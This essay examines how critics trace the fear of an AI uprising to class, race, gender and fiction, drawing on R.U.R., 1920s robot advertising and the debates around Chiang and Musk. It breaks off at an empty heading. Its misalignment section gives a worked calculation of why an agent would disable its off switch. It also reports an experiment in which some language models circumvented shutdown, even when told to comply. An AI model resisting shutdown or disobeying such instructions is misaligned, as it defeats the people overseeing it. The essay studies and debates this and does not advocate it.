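# Class, Race, Gender and Culture as Explanations for the Fear of an AI Uprising

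## What an AI uprising means, and what critics say about those who fear it

An AI uprising is an imagined event in which machines built to serve people rebel and take control. The story has appeared in fiction since at least Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot". More recently, philosophers, computer scientists and technology executives have described a related danger as real. Some of them call it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Since about 2015, some writers and scholars have responded that the fear has more to do with the people who hold it than with machines. On this view, owners fear their workers, descendants of colonisers fear being colonised, and men used to dominance fear losing it.

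The magazine essay *The Existential Paranoia Fueling Elon Musk's Fear of AI* (Document Journal, 2018) plainly argues that privileged people picture an AI rebellion in terms of their own ideology: they exploit others, so they expect others to exploit them. One of its examples comes from Musk, the head of the car company Tesla, who imagined a self-improving AI that is told to get rid of spam email and concludes that the best way is to get rid of humans, because humans produce spam. The essay says little about whether such a program could exist and focuses on why a man like Musk would think of it. It adds that Tesla would not let its workers unionise, and calls the AI that Musk dreads "the exploited person in revolt". A month later, the Boing Boing blog post *Why does Elon Musk think that AI is going to kill us* (2018) reproduced the essay's central paragraphs.

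### Uprising and takeover

Musk's example does not quite fit the essay's reading of the spam filter as a worker who has had enough. The filter has no grievance and does not want freedom or wages. It would remove people for the same reason it removes junk mail.

The older of two fears about AI is that servants will come to resent their masters and turn on them. Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), a survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, pairs the fear that AI will turn against people with the hope that it will give them power over others. The newer fear is of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control that people cannot reverse, whether or not the systems resent anyone. An uprising that succeeded permanently would be one kind of takeover, but a takeover could also happen without a rebellion, through systems pursuing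 some other goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an intelligent alien would at least be a product of evolution, so it might well feel group loyalty or resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about such things, and its one final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. To illustrate the usual mistake, he borrowed an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk: old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and never asked why a giant insect would. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two of the best-known people who warn of an AI takeover, criticized the uprising story for projecting human motives onto machines some years before critics accused them of something similar.

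### Misalignment and instrumental convergence

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its makers or users intended. Writers define it in different ways. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosopher's critique of the takeover argument, cites one definition based on whether a system's goals are undesirable to people and another based on unintended behaviour arising from problems with its objectives. Under either definition, misalignment can be trivial. Thorstad imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

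An AI can act against its designers' intentions without rebelling against anyone. This can happen because the reward in training is a poor stand-in for what the designers wanted. One agent was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. It can also happen because a goal that worked in training leads to different behavior in new surroundings. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake, and it ignored the chests where keys were plentiful.

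People can switch off a misaligned system, such as one that hoards keys, so the worry about takeover depends on a further thesis. This thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, set out an early version. It listed several "drives" that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. His standard example, in a conference talk published as a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a robot that cares only about chess. It can't play chess if it is turned off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. For similar reasons, it would try to copy itself and take over other machines.

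Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims would improve their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can have a good reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

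Suppose an agent scores 1 if it finishes a task and 0 if it does not. It succeeds 90% of the time when it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that its operator switches it off before it is done. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it first disables the switch, its expected score is 0.90. An agent that picks the action with the higher expected score will therefore disable the switch. The difference, 0.18, is the chance of success multiplied by the chance of shutdown (0.9 × 0.2), so it does not depend on the nature of the task or on any feeling about the operator.

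The result depends on the case's assumptions, including that the agent knows about the switch and can reach it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from Utrecht University, objects on this ground. It argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of chess moves it searches, so no amount of computing power would make it guard its plug. That seems right about a chess program, but the objection has less force against an agent that can run commands on the computer where its shutdown script is stored.

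The case also assumes that disabling the switch carries no penalty and always works. If the attempt fails a quarter of the time, and failure means certain shutdown, the expected score falls to 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, and the agent scores higher by leaving the switch alone. The agent also gains nothing by staying on if the operator would replace it with an equally good one and the score counts the task as finished whoever finishes it. Some goals even reverse the incentive to stay on. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, mentions the goal of turning oneself off, though he thinks such goals are irrelevant to most real systems.

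Most importantly, the agent values only the score. If it also placed a value of 0.2 on leaving its operator in charge, accepting the switch would be worth 0.92 to it and disabling the switch 0.90. Thorstad makes the general point with an everyday example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals will not necessarily do something just because it would serve one of them. It is even less certain that the agent would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as the takeover argument requires. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but doubts how much one can predict from it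 without knowing an agent's final goals. He concludes that one can predict more from it for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

Researchers have begun to test directly whether AI models resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were instructed to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to carry out the shutdown. Thorstad accepts that some systems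 resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that this tells us little about cases where catastrophe is at stake, since nothing in the task could do significant harm. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The results still bear on the distinction between the two fears, because the models' behaviour can be explained by the shutdown getting in the way of their task, without supposing that they resented the researchers.

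The argument that AI would try to take over applies only to agents that care about little besides their goal and have a good chance of succeeding at a takeover. People who accept the argument can still disagree about whether anyone will build such agents. A critic who wants to explain the fear socially must therefore separately explain why people imagine machines as resentful servants and why some people find the single-minded maximiser believable as an intelligent machine.

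### Privilege and projection

Critics usually explain both with the same two concepts. One is privilege, an unearned advantage that comes from a person's place in a class, racial or gender order and that those who have it often do not notice. The writer Pamela McCorduck, who had known the founders of AI research since the 1960s, argued in *Panic and Privilege* (2020) that the wave of alarm in the mid-2010s came from the threat that AI posed to "privileged white men", who had always been the cleverest people around and now faced something that might be cleverer.

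Privilege can also produce the fear without wounded pride. People whom biased hiring software or predictive policing will never affect may have nothing to fear from AI except a disaster that harms everyone. The researcher Kate Crawford made this kind of argument in a 2016 newspaper article, and *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records it as a standing complaint of the AI ethics research community against the AI safety community. The two communities overlap, but AI ethics works mainly on harms to people from systems in use, and AI safety works mainly on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe.

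Projection means attributing one's own motives or conduct to someone or something else. In psychology the word often also implies that people do this unconsciously, to avoid facing the trait in themselves. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang relied on this stronger sense, though he didn't use the word, when he wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists had made "a devil in their own image", a machine that stops at nothing, as their own companies do. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes him in a hostile reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). Alexander agrees that companies resemble the feared machines, since he regards both as processes that optimise for one thing and disregard the rest of what people value, but he objects to explaining the fear as projection. In his own practice he is reluctant to call anything projection until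 he knows the patient very well, because the interpretation is so easy to make. He parodies it by suggesting that physicists came to believe in chain reactions because they were living through a chain of events that ended in the atom bomb.

Projection also accounts for less of the critics' case than they tend to assume. The Document Journal essay argues both that tech barons fear an AI that is too much like themselves and that they fear it as a version of the people they exploit. Only the first is projection in the ordinary sense, in which the boss attributes his own motives to the machine. In the second, the machine stands for the worker, and the boss expects retaliation, perhaps with good reason. The first reading fits the maximiser of the takeover argument and the second fits the uprising of fiction, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

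### Four claims that critics run together

The same essay makes four claims, and critics of the fear often move between them without marking the change.

The origin claim is that a social position or a history caused the fear or made it persuasive. In the essay, the cause is exploitation. Since resemblances are easy to find, as Alexander's parody shows, this claim needs evidence of an actual link, such as writers who drew on real revolts, or fear that varies with social position among people who have encountered the same arguments.

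The distribution claim is that the fear is found mainly among privileged groups. The essay says of the people it discusses that "they are all men", and McCorduck writes that very few women took up the alarm in the same way. Both describe people with a public platform, so testing the claim requires surveys of representative samples that compare groups while controlling for factors such as familiarity with AI.

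The priority claim is that the fear draws attention and money away from harms to less powerful people. The essay's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts and police use to estimate whether offenders will reoffend. The essay says that COMPAS reproduced racial profiling while the tech barons worried about something else. Supporting the priority claim would require records of funding, staff, press coverage or legislation, and an estimate of where those resources would otherwise have gone. Bristow and colleagues note that people on the safety side sometimes dispute that there is an imbalance. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a partisan survey from that side, denies that anyone has to choose between the two concerns and suggests that work on safe machines would help with the other problems too. It mostly asserts this without demonstrating it, but critics also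 cannot assume that a grant for one kind of research takes money from the other.

The last claim is the debunking one, that the fear's social origin is a reason to give it less credence. The essay makes this claim in a single sentence, which grants that AI poses a risk, denies that the risk is existential, and moves directly to what the barons' fears reveal about their worldview. To support this inference, a critic would need to show that people would hold the belief whether or not it was true, and that they have no independent grounds for it.

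Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Slave revolts may have given robot stories their plot, and that plot may now frighten people of every background equally. In that case the origin claim would be true and the distribution claim false. If surveys found the fear concentrated among well-paid software engineers, the reason might be that engineers had read more of the arguments. The distribution claim would then be true, but the fear wouldn't have the origin that critics have in mind. Takeover could be a serious danger even if the people working on it were diverting money from research on discriminatory software. A fear can also have a social origin and still be justified, as when a landlord fears his tenants because he has treated them badly.

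## Robot revolt in fiction since 1920

The fear of an uprising has the better documented history of the two. Historians can draw on Čapek's letters, reviews of the first productions, union journals and company advertisements, which sometimes show whether the people who told or watched stories of robot revolt had real workers or slaves in mind.

### The Robots of *R.U.R.*

Čapek, a Czech writer and newspaper columnist, set his play on an island where the company Rossum's Universal Robots manufactures artificial workers. His Robots are flesh rather than metal, and the factory mixes the ingredients for a thousand at a time. They look so human that Helena Glory, who has come on behalf of a Humanity League to free them, mistakes the manager's Robot typist for a woman and the human managers for Robots.

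The first act of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, in the English version of 1923, is largely a satire on labour costs. When Helena mentions that her town council has engaged some Robots to sweep the streets, the general manager, Harry Domin, corrects her by saying that the council bought them. The firm's founding engineer designed the Robots by leaving out anything human that does not help with work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. A Robot costs 150 dollars, fully dressed, and replaces two and a half workmen. One of the scientists is fitting them with pain nerves "for industrial reasons", because Robots that feel nothing put their hands into the machinery. Domin accepts that workers all over the world will lose their jobs, but he expects goods to become almost free within ten years, after which nobody will need a job.

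Ten years later, people have used Robots as soldiers and police against other people, human births have fallen, and the Robots have formed an international organisation. Helena burns the secret formula for making them, hoping to end the violence. Domin plans to open a factory in every country and make national Robots who will hate foreign ones, but the rebels reach the island first. They kill everyone there except the builder, Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Without the formula they cannot make more Robots, and they face extinction until two of the most advanced Robots fall in love.

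Čapek credited his brother Josef with the word "robot". The technology analyst John Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, derives it from *robota*, the forced labour of serfs, and traces that to a Slavic root meaning "slave". The synopsis printed with the 1923 English version translates it as "worker", and American reviewers variously used "worker", "drudge", "labourer" and "slave". The choice affects how people read the play, because "worker" suggests a story about class, while "slave", at least to an American, suggests one about race. The serfs who performed *robota* were neither wage workers nor slaves on American plantations.

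The Robots as first designed have no grievance. Domin's Robot typist would let him have her cut open, and she doesn't know whether she fears death. A revolt becomes possible only after the scientist Dr Gall secretly changes the formula, because Helena wants the Robots to be more like people. The few hundred he alters become the ringleaders. One of them, Radius, smashes some statues, and Helena tries to save him from the stamping mill. When she tells him that she wanted to show the world that Robots are people's equals, he answers, "I don't want any master. I want to be master over others."

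After the Robots' victory, Radius tells Alquist that anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate, and that Alquist need only "read history". The historian Tobias Higbie (2012) quotes this explanation in *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, a study of how the play's first audiences received it. Radius had done his reading in the factory library, where Helena had sent him to work. Čapek's play therefore already contained an idea close to that of the recent critics, that people have taught their servants what to do to them. In the plot, however, the Robots really have learned domination from human beings. The managers are not imagining it, so "projection" is the wrong word.

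Čapek partly explained his own fear in the *Saturday Review*, a London magazine, where he said that the product of the human brain had escaped the control of human hands. He described old Rossum, the inventor, as a scientific materialist who wanted to prove God unnecessary, and young Rossum as a modern scientist who cares only about production. This supports Jordan, who places the play in the tradition of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, where people suffer for having tried to play God. That tradition centers on a maker and his creature, and neither needs to be anyone's employer or slave.

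Higbie also quotes a letter in which Čapek explained to the actress he loved why he had given up an earlier ending in which the Robots triumph. Partly, he wanted to imagine a happy outcome for the two of them. But he had also grown anxious that somebody might lead "the ignorant mass man against the world and God", just as he himself had led his mechanisms wherever he liked. The letter is very direct evidence for the origin claim, because in it Čapek himself connects his Robots with real crowds. But Čapek, a small-town doctor's son who distrusted both communism and fascism, dreaded the person who would lead the crowd, which is different from a master's fear of his servants.

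### Reviewers, unions and the rebels

*R.U.R.* opened in New York in October 1922 and ran for more than 180 performances. Workers around the world had recently gone on strike in unprecedented numbers, and the Bolsheviks had taken power in Russia. Higbie compares how the mainstream press wrote about the Robots with how unions and radicals did, and finds that their views divided along class lines.

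John Corbin of the *New York Times* thought that *R.U.R.* dramatised the themes of Lothrop Stoddard's *The Revolt Against Civilization* (1922), a bestseller that blamed revolutions on "inferior" elements whom philanthropy had kept alive. Corbin wrote that civilisation's true enemy was "the mechanized human being". Robert Allerton Parker, writing in *The Independent*, saw the Robots as a proletariat that threatened to overwhelm the finer things by its numbers. He objected to the Robots' inability to reproduce, because he thought the real proletariat was a menace due to how fast it multiplied. A *Times* reader in Brooklyn thought the moral was that libraries and community houses only confuse workers by making them want better things.

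The writers explicitly state that the Robots remind them of workers, and they describe those workers as a danger. For this audience, in these years, the origin claim is about as well supported as a claim of its kind can be. Corbin's use of Stoddard also shows how closely class and race could be joined in the same fear.

Labour writers interpreted the play differently. Rosa Knuuti, reviewing it for the magazine of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, explained that the "people" whom the Robots exterminate represent the ruling class. A writer for the electrical workers' union found the Robots' march on the company's office more exciting than a Harold Lloyd film, and approvingly summarised the plot as Robots rebelling, forming a union and running the world on behalf of Robots. The reviewer for *Labor Age* recommended the play as a warning to capitalism but complained that Čapek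 had no good answer to how workers should rule once they had won.

Victor Olander, an officer of the Illinois State Federation of Labor, retold the plot in speeches to union conventions in the late 1920s, but he did not simply identify with the rebels. He used the story to attack employers who kept industrial knowledge to themselves, as the company in the story keeps its formula. He also said that "a sort of robot" was growing up among the hordes of unskilled workers whom the unions had failed to organise. Olander wanted to bring these workers into the unions, but he too saw robots among workers who ranked below his own members.

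The left-wing magazine Red Wedge states that working-class audiences of the time tended to identify with the Robots. Higbie's evidence is narrower. It comes from reviewers, editors and officials of the labour movement, who had political reasons to read the play as they did, and it does not show how ordinary workers in the audience felt. It does show that the same plot could alarm some people and please others. Fear among masters may explain why Corbin and Parker found the revolt horrible, but it cannot by itself explain why the story was popular, since some of those who enjoyed it wanted the Robots to win.

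### From rebel to replacement

Over the next fifteen years, robots came to be portrayed as machines, as the play's costumes show. In New York in 1922, the Robots wore black trousers and grey tops and had angular haircuts. In a 1929 New York production they had riveted helmets, and when the BBC televised the play in 1938 they wore metallic headgear and shoulder pads. Also in 1929, a British showman brought to America a talking metal figure with "R.U.R." across its chest. Newspapers also used the word "robot" for remote-controlled devices that could do little more than throw a switch.

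The threat that robots represented changed as their bodies did. During the Depression, unions used the mechanical man as a symbol of jobs lost to machines. In 1931 the American Federation of Musicians ran advertisements against recorded music in cinemas, rebuking "the Robot and his sponsors" for replacing real culture with canned music. Two years later the *New York Times* remarked that "robot" had once meant men reduced to machines but now meant machines raised almost to the level of humanity.

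Higbie offers two explanations for why the rebellious worker disappeared from this picture, without choosing between them. Labour writers may have succeeded in discrediting the idea that workers were a mindless mass, or business may have gained enough power over the public imagination to make revolt harder to picture. On either account, the person with most reason to fear a robot had changed from the factory owner in 1922 to the cinema pianist in 1931.

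*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* classifies these two fears separately. Cave and Dihal identified four hopes in the works they surveyed and paired each with a fear. People hope for longer lives but fear losing their identity or humanity in the process. They hope for a life free of work but fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, as an artificial friend or lover might, but fear that people will then have no use for one another. Finally, they hope for power but fear an uprising. Cave and Dihal use the idea of control to connect the hope and fear in each pair.

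The classification's last pair, dominance and uprising, fits the critics' argument, since anyone who wants machines in order to dominate other people has a particular reason to worry about the machines' obedience. The pair about work applies more to wage earners, because they have the most to lose when a machine can do their jobs. Someone who tells an interviewer that robots frighten them could have either fear in mind. The classification also sorts works, not readers, so it can show which fears writers have put into stories but not which classes or races share them.

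### Mechanical slaves in America

While unions used the robot to protest, American electrical companies used machines with human features to reassure the public, often in the language of slavery. In December 1926 General Electric ran an advertisement headed "Slaves", with a drawing of a dark-skinned man bent under a heavy load. The company called electric motors "America's slaves" and quoted Oscar Wilde as saying that civilisation requires slaves and that machines should fill the role. Higbie, who found the advertisement in the journal of the electrical workers' union, remarks that it invited readers to think of themselves as slave owners. Those readers were electricians, so the company was offering this fantasy to workers as well as to their employers.

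Westinghouse, General Electric's competitor, built six mechanical men and women between 1927 and 1939 and showed them at department stores, clubs, colleges and fairs. The historian Dustin Abnet's *The American Robot* (2020) describes the most openly racial of them, "Rastus", which the company first exhibited in 1930. The robot had black rubber skin, overalls and the name of a minstrel-show character. In the act, an engineer used a bow to shoot a beam of light at a photoelectric cell in the robot's eye. The signal set off a fuse that knocked an apple from its head. The robot then stood up, bowed or swept the floor on command. The *Chicago Daily Tribune* reported that the engineer had told his audience of "new slaves", meaning electrons, and added that these, unlike all other creations, were exactly alike and could be depended on.

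Rastus was the only black robot of the six, so it would be weak evidence on its own. The others were white or metallic, smoked cigarettes and told jokes. But the talk of slaves extended beyond Rastus. *The danger of the past was that men became slaves*, a post on the blog (Roughly) Daily, reproduces several more of Abnet's examples from an article by Matthew Wills. In 1927 the science editor of the *New York Times* praised the first Westinghouse machine as a mechanical slave that obeyed "without the usual human arguing, impudence or procrastination". In 1930 the president of Westinghouse argued in the company's magazine that art, science and leisure could not have existed for anyone without the exploitation of other people's muscles.

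Abnet's best-known claim is that the most common robot story in American science fiction of the 1920s and 1930s was about white men who use their cunning, strength and willpower to restore their authority over robots who ought to be their slaves. The quoted passage includes no count of stories, so it is best read as a specialist's description of the genre. The robots in these stories lose and go back to work, whereas Čapek's Robots win and kill all but one of the humans. Such stories could comfort readers who feared a revolt, and Westinghouse wanted its robot performances to have the same effect. Abnet argues that the company was worried by growing public scepticism about the machine age and designed its robots to counter popular culture's image of the rampaging robot, though he adds that audiences did not necessarily accept the message.

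In an interview with Cal State Fullerton, where he teaches, Abnet named three things that set American robots apart. The first is the experience of racialised slavery, which he still sees in descriptions of robots as "new slaves". The second is Protestant Christianity, which in his view separates humans from machines more sharply than other faiths do. The third is the Western, which gave American writers the plot of white men using violence to restore humanity's power. Only the first is a claim about masters and slaves, and nothing in the Westinghouse material shows how much each contributed.

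In a 2024 review of the book for the Society for U.S. Intellectual History (S-USIH), the reviewer accepts that robots gave elite white men a way to treat other people as less than human, but wishes that Abnet had spent longer on robots as symbols of dissent and rebellion. This matters here because a history based largely on the work of white engineers and magazine writers will mainly reflect their hopes and fears.

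### Slave revolts and sympathy for the rebel

Since the 2010s it has become common to describe the robot uprising as a disguised slave revolt. In *Rude mechanicals*, the Australian writer John Bailey (2014) bases this reading on jokes that robots will take our jobs, that they are wired differently from us and that they will enslave us if we give them too much freedom. He suggests that replacing "robots" with the name of any minority makes the structure of these jokes plain. He also maintains that the Robots acquired silver skin at the play's New York premiere, which would make the racial meaning hard to miss. Higbie's description of that production mentions the uniforms and the haircuts but not silver skin. Without that detail, Bailey's argument rests on a resemblance between how people talk about robots and how they talk about minorities.

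Kanta Dihal's *Enslaved Minds* (2020), a chapter in a collection on the history of stories about AI, makes a more careful comparison between the long history of slave revolts and three works: *R.U.R.*, Jo Walton's Thessaly novels (2014–2016) and the film *Blade Runner* (1982), in which artificial people called replicants turn on their maker. Dihal argues, mainly on moral grounds, that a machine with mental faculties might raise a question of justice, unlike one with only muscle power. If human slaves were right to rebel, an intelligent machine could be too. Popular Science's *Rise, O Machines* takes a similar view of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which learns that the crew means to switch it off and faces "the horror and powerlessness of being intelligent property". Someone who watches these films with that view is partly on the machine's side, as the electricians'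 reviewer was in 1929.

The critic Charles Tonderai Mudede (2024), in *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?*, an essay for the art journal e-flux, complains that most film robots have forgotten their own history. His example is the dying speech of the replicant Roy Batty in *Blade Runner*, who mourns that the wonders he has seen will be lost with him. Mudede compares this speech with the words of the slave in Voltaire's *Candide*, who has lost a hand and a leg on a sugar plantation and tells two travellers that this is the price at which Europe eats sugar. Mudede argues that if Batty had spoken those words, the audience would have seen a direct link to the slave revolts of the Americas, but Hollywood turned a political grievance into a metaphysical one.

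He also finds that the machines that rebel in films are nearly always soldiers or household servants. Films hardly ever show the machines that cut labour costs in factories and banks, although these are the ones that threaten people's wages. His one exception is *Sleep Dealer* (2008), in which workers in Mexico operate construction robots in the United States by remote control. Higbie reached much the same conclusion about recent films and television. In the 2000s series *Battlestar Galactica*, the rebel machines began as servants but look sleek and corporate, and the working-class heroes are human.

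Abnet cites open references to slavery by companies and newspapers, while Mudede treats its absence from the films as a kind of forgetting. Each may be right about his own material, but the Westinghouse president's remark about other people's muscles is much better evidence than anything Roy Batty leaves out. A theory that counted both the presence and the absence of slavery as support could never be proved wrong.

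Mudede's most useful example for testing the critics' account is "Clear", a 1983 track by the Detroit duo Cybotron in which machines revolt and erase everything human. Cybotron presents this as a good thing. Mudede connects the track with the collapse of industrial Detroit and the disappointed hopes of the city's Black communities, and he hears in it a wish to wipe out the memory of slavery along with the rest of the past. A year later the Brooklyn band Newcleus, working in a neighbouring style, made a song about the same subject as a warning, with machines that have come for people's souls.

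Stories about intelligent machines are much older than 1920. In an interview published as Digital Earth's *Break the Digital Monoculture*, Dihal traced them back to the *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus makes artificial women to help in his forge. In another Greek story, he makes Talos, a bronze giant who guards Crete by throwing boulders at pirates. In the collection that contains Dihal's chapter, E. R. Truitt found medieval writers who imagined artificial beings that would spy, guard boundaries and serve the powerful as slaves. Resenha Crítica's *AI Narratives*, a review of the collection, identifies the idea of the machine as a slave throughout this history.

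The idea of artificial servants is much older than industrial capitalism and the Atlantic slave trade, so neither can have produced it, though they could have changed it. In Dihal's account, the women in the forge and the giant on Crete do the work they were made for, and neither turns on its master. A defender of the origin claim could reply that ancient Greece had slaves and medieval Europe had serfs, so the people who imagined machines doing their work always depended on forced labour. That is possible, but it would be hard to test without comparable stories from societies that had no servants.

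### The path from fiction to AI research

A critic who uses these stories to explain present-day warnings needs evidence that the stories reached the people giving the warnings. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, a feature about the research group Cave and Dihal belonged to, quotes the claim that most AI narratives are written for and by young white men, and that this "directly influences AI researchers". Dihal's example is Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the rules meant to keep the robots in his fiction from harming people. The US Navy referred to the laws in a 100-page report, although Asimov devised them to generate plots, which required them to go wrong.

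The Navy's report shows that fiction can enter official thinking, but not that it made anyone afraid, or that a researcher who grew up on robot films would have found the case for an AI takeover unconvincing without them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky obviously knew the old plots, since they used pulp magazine covers as an example. The stories may have prepared the two men to take the danger seriously, but the men may equally have recognised a bad argument and looked for a better one.

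The plots also differ in why the machines resist, which is where any borrowing would have to show. Čapek's Robots do nothing against their owners until Dr Gall makes them more like people, whereas Omohundro's chess robot needs no such change to resist being switched off.

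## Class as an explanation: owners, firms and professional workers

The critics who reviewed *R.U.R.* in 1922 wrote that the Robots reminded them of workers. Recent writers who trace the fear of AI to class have to infer the connection, and they disagree about what it is. Some argue that rich people expect machines to exploit them because they exploit others. Some argue that the superintelligent machine represents the profit-seeking firm. Others argue that the frightened people are professionals, who owe their position to their intelligence and could lose that position. These accounts sometimes appear in the same book, but they imply that different groups should be afraid.

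### Employers who expect to be exploited

Katherine Cross gives the popular version of this account in her Document Journal essay on Musk, in the paragraphs that Boing Boing reposted. She compares the technology barons to Rush Limbaugh, the conservative radio host, who claimed he had a nightmare that he was a slave building a sphinx that looked like Barack Obama. In her view, privileged people imagine losing power as trading places with the people beneath them. She adds that anyone who admires emotionless logic will come to fear being "the rounding error in someone else's logical calculations".

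This could be true without any unconscious process. An employer who has cut the pay of people who couldn't resist knows from experience how the strong treat the weak. If he hears that something much stronger than him may soon exist, that experience gives him a reason to worry that someone who has only dealt with equals doesn't have.

But Cross has little evidence that Musk came to his views this way. Musk's hostility to unions shows how he treats workers, but not why he worries about AI. The New York critics named the workers they feared, whereas Musk talks about machines that have no grievance and were given a harmless task. Comparing employers would provide better evidence. If Cross is right, those who fought their workers hardest should fear AI more than other employers who have read the same arguments.

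The blogger who reposted Cross's paragraphs added a separate idea, that business leaders are terrified that the corporations they claim to run actually control them. This fear does not involve their workers.

### The firm as a model for the machine

Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, which BuzzFeed News published in December 2017, starts from another of Musk's examples, an AI that picks strawberries, keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang argues that many technologists take this scenario seriously, while most people find it absurd, because technologists are used to companies that behave the same way. A startup aims to grow exponentially, destroy its competitors and become a monopoly. When Uber needed more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the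 payments from their earnings.

Chiang finds two more similarities between the strawberry picker and corporations. Both lack what psychologists call "insight", the ability to recognise a pattern in one's own behaviour. The strawberry picker can solve problems that no human can, but it never considers whether its plan is a good idea. Corporations don't either, Chiang argues, because capitalism does not reward executives for doing so. Both also lack outside control. People who warn about AI tend to dismiss the suggestion of an off switch, and Chiang attributes this to the libertarian attitude of Silicon Valley, where the only question is who is going to stop you. But Omohundro had already used his chess robot to explain the missing off switch without appealing to politics.

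Chiang doesn't think the warnings are a trick. He observes that if technology companies were using them to distract people from the sale of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg would be issuing the loudest ones, but Zuckerberg was fairly complacent about AI. That complacency is also a problem for Chiang's own theory. Facebook, whose motto was once "Move fast and break things", is one of his main examples of a company that resembles the strawberry picker, so its founder should have been among the first to find the strawberry picker believable.

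Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex in January 2018. He accepts the likeness but denies that it shows whether the machines are dangerous. He points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody takes this as proof that engineers will never build one. He imagines a writer who dismisses global warming because Hollywood celebrities warn about it and Hollywood has covered up sexual harassment. He also argues that the likeness isn't peculiar to capitalism, because evolution selects for reproductive fitness and politics selects for electability, regardless of everything else.

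Alexander also disputes the history. He says the modern argument came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago, and that scientists such as Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the Silicon Valley tycoons did. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, is much closer to Chiang in his politics, but his Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the idea of machines that improve themselves back further, to the mathematicians John von Neumann in the 1950s and Irving John Good in the 1960s. Chiang could fairly answer that he wanted to explain why technologists believed the argument, not who thought of it first, but his explanation would still not cover the philosophers and mathematicians.

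Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and only using AI to illustrate it. This is true of most of the essay, but Chiang also writes that the fears reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue, and not necessarily a real threat. His direct argument for doubting the threat is that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems nobody else can understand. One reader on Slate Star Codex replied that a sufficiently powerful mathematician who cared only about theorems would turn other people's atoms into more brain. This is the instrumental convergence argument, which Chiang's essay does not answer.

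According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang later examined the assumptions behind an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design better and better versions of themselves, and found them less plausible the more closely he looked. This argument is more direct than the comparison with Uber because it is about what machines can do, and its merit doesn't depend on Silicon Valley.

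### When the likeness supports the fear

The behaviour of firms can also support the argument of the people Chiang criticises. Alexander remarks that Facebook "knows" that people value their offline friendships, because its employees know this, but has no incentive to act on it. Chiang says nearly the same about executives, who are presumably capable of insight but gain nothing by using it. If an organisation can have all the insight it needs and still not act on it, it is hard to be confident that a machine will restrain itself just because it is clever enough to see the harm.

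One of Alexander's commenters links to a piece by the novelist Charles Stross, who calls corporations "slow AI" and uses their history to predict what computers will do. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick warns that AI working exactly as its makers intend could concentrate capital until another political order replaces liberal democracy, perhaps irreversibly.

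Corporations are an imperfect precedent for an AI takeover. They depend on customers and courts, and on employees who can resign, strike or talk to journalists. They have done a great deal of damage, but none has taken permanent control of the world. Their history shows that people can build things they struggle to restrain, but an AI takeover would also require a machine that could do without people's cooperation.

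### A will that belongs to nobody

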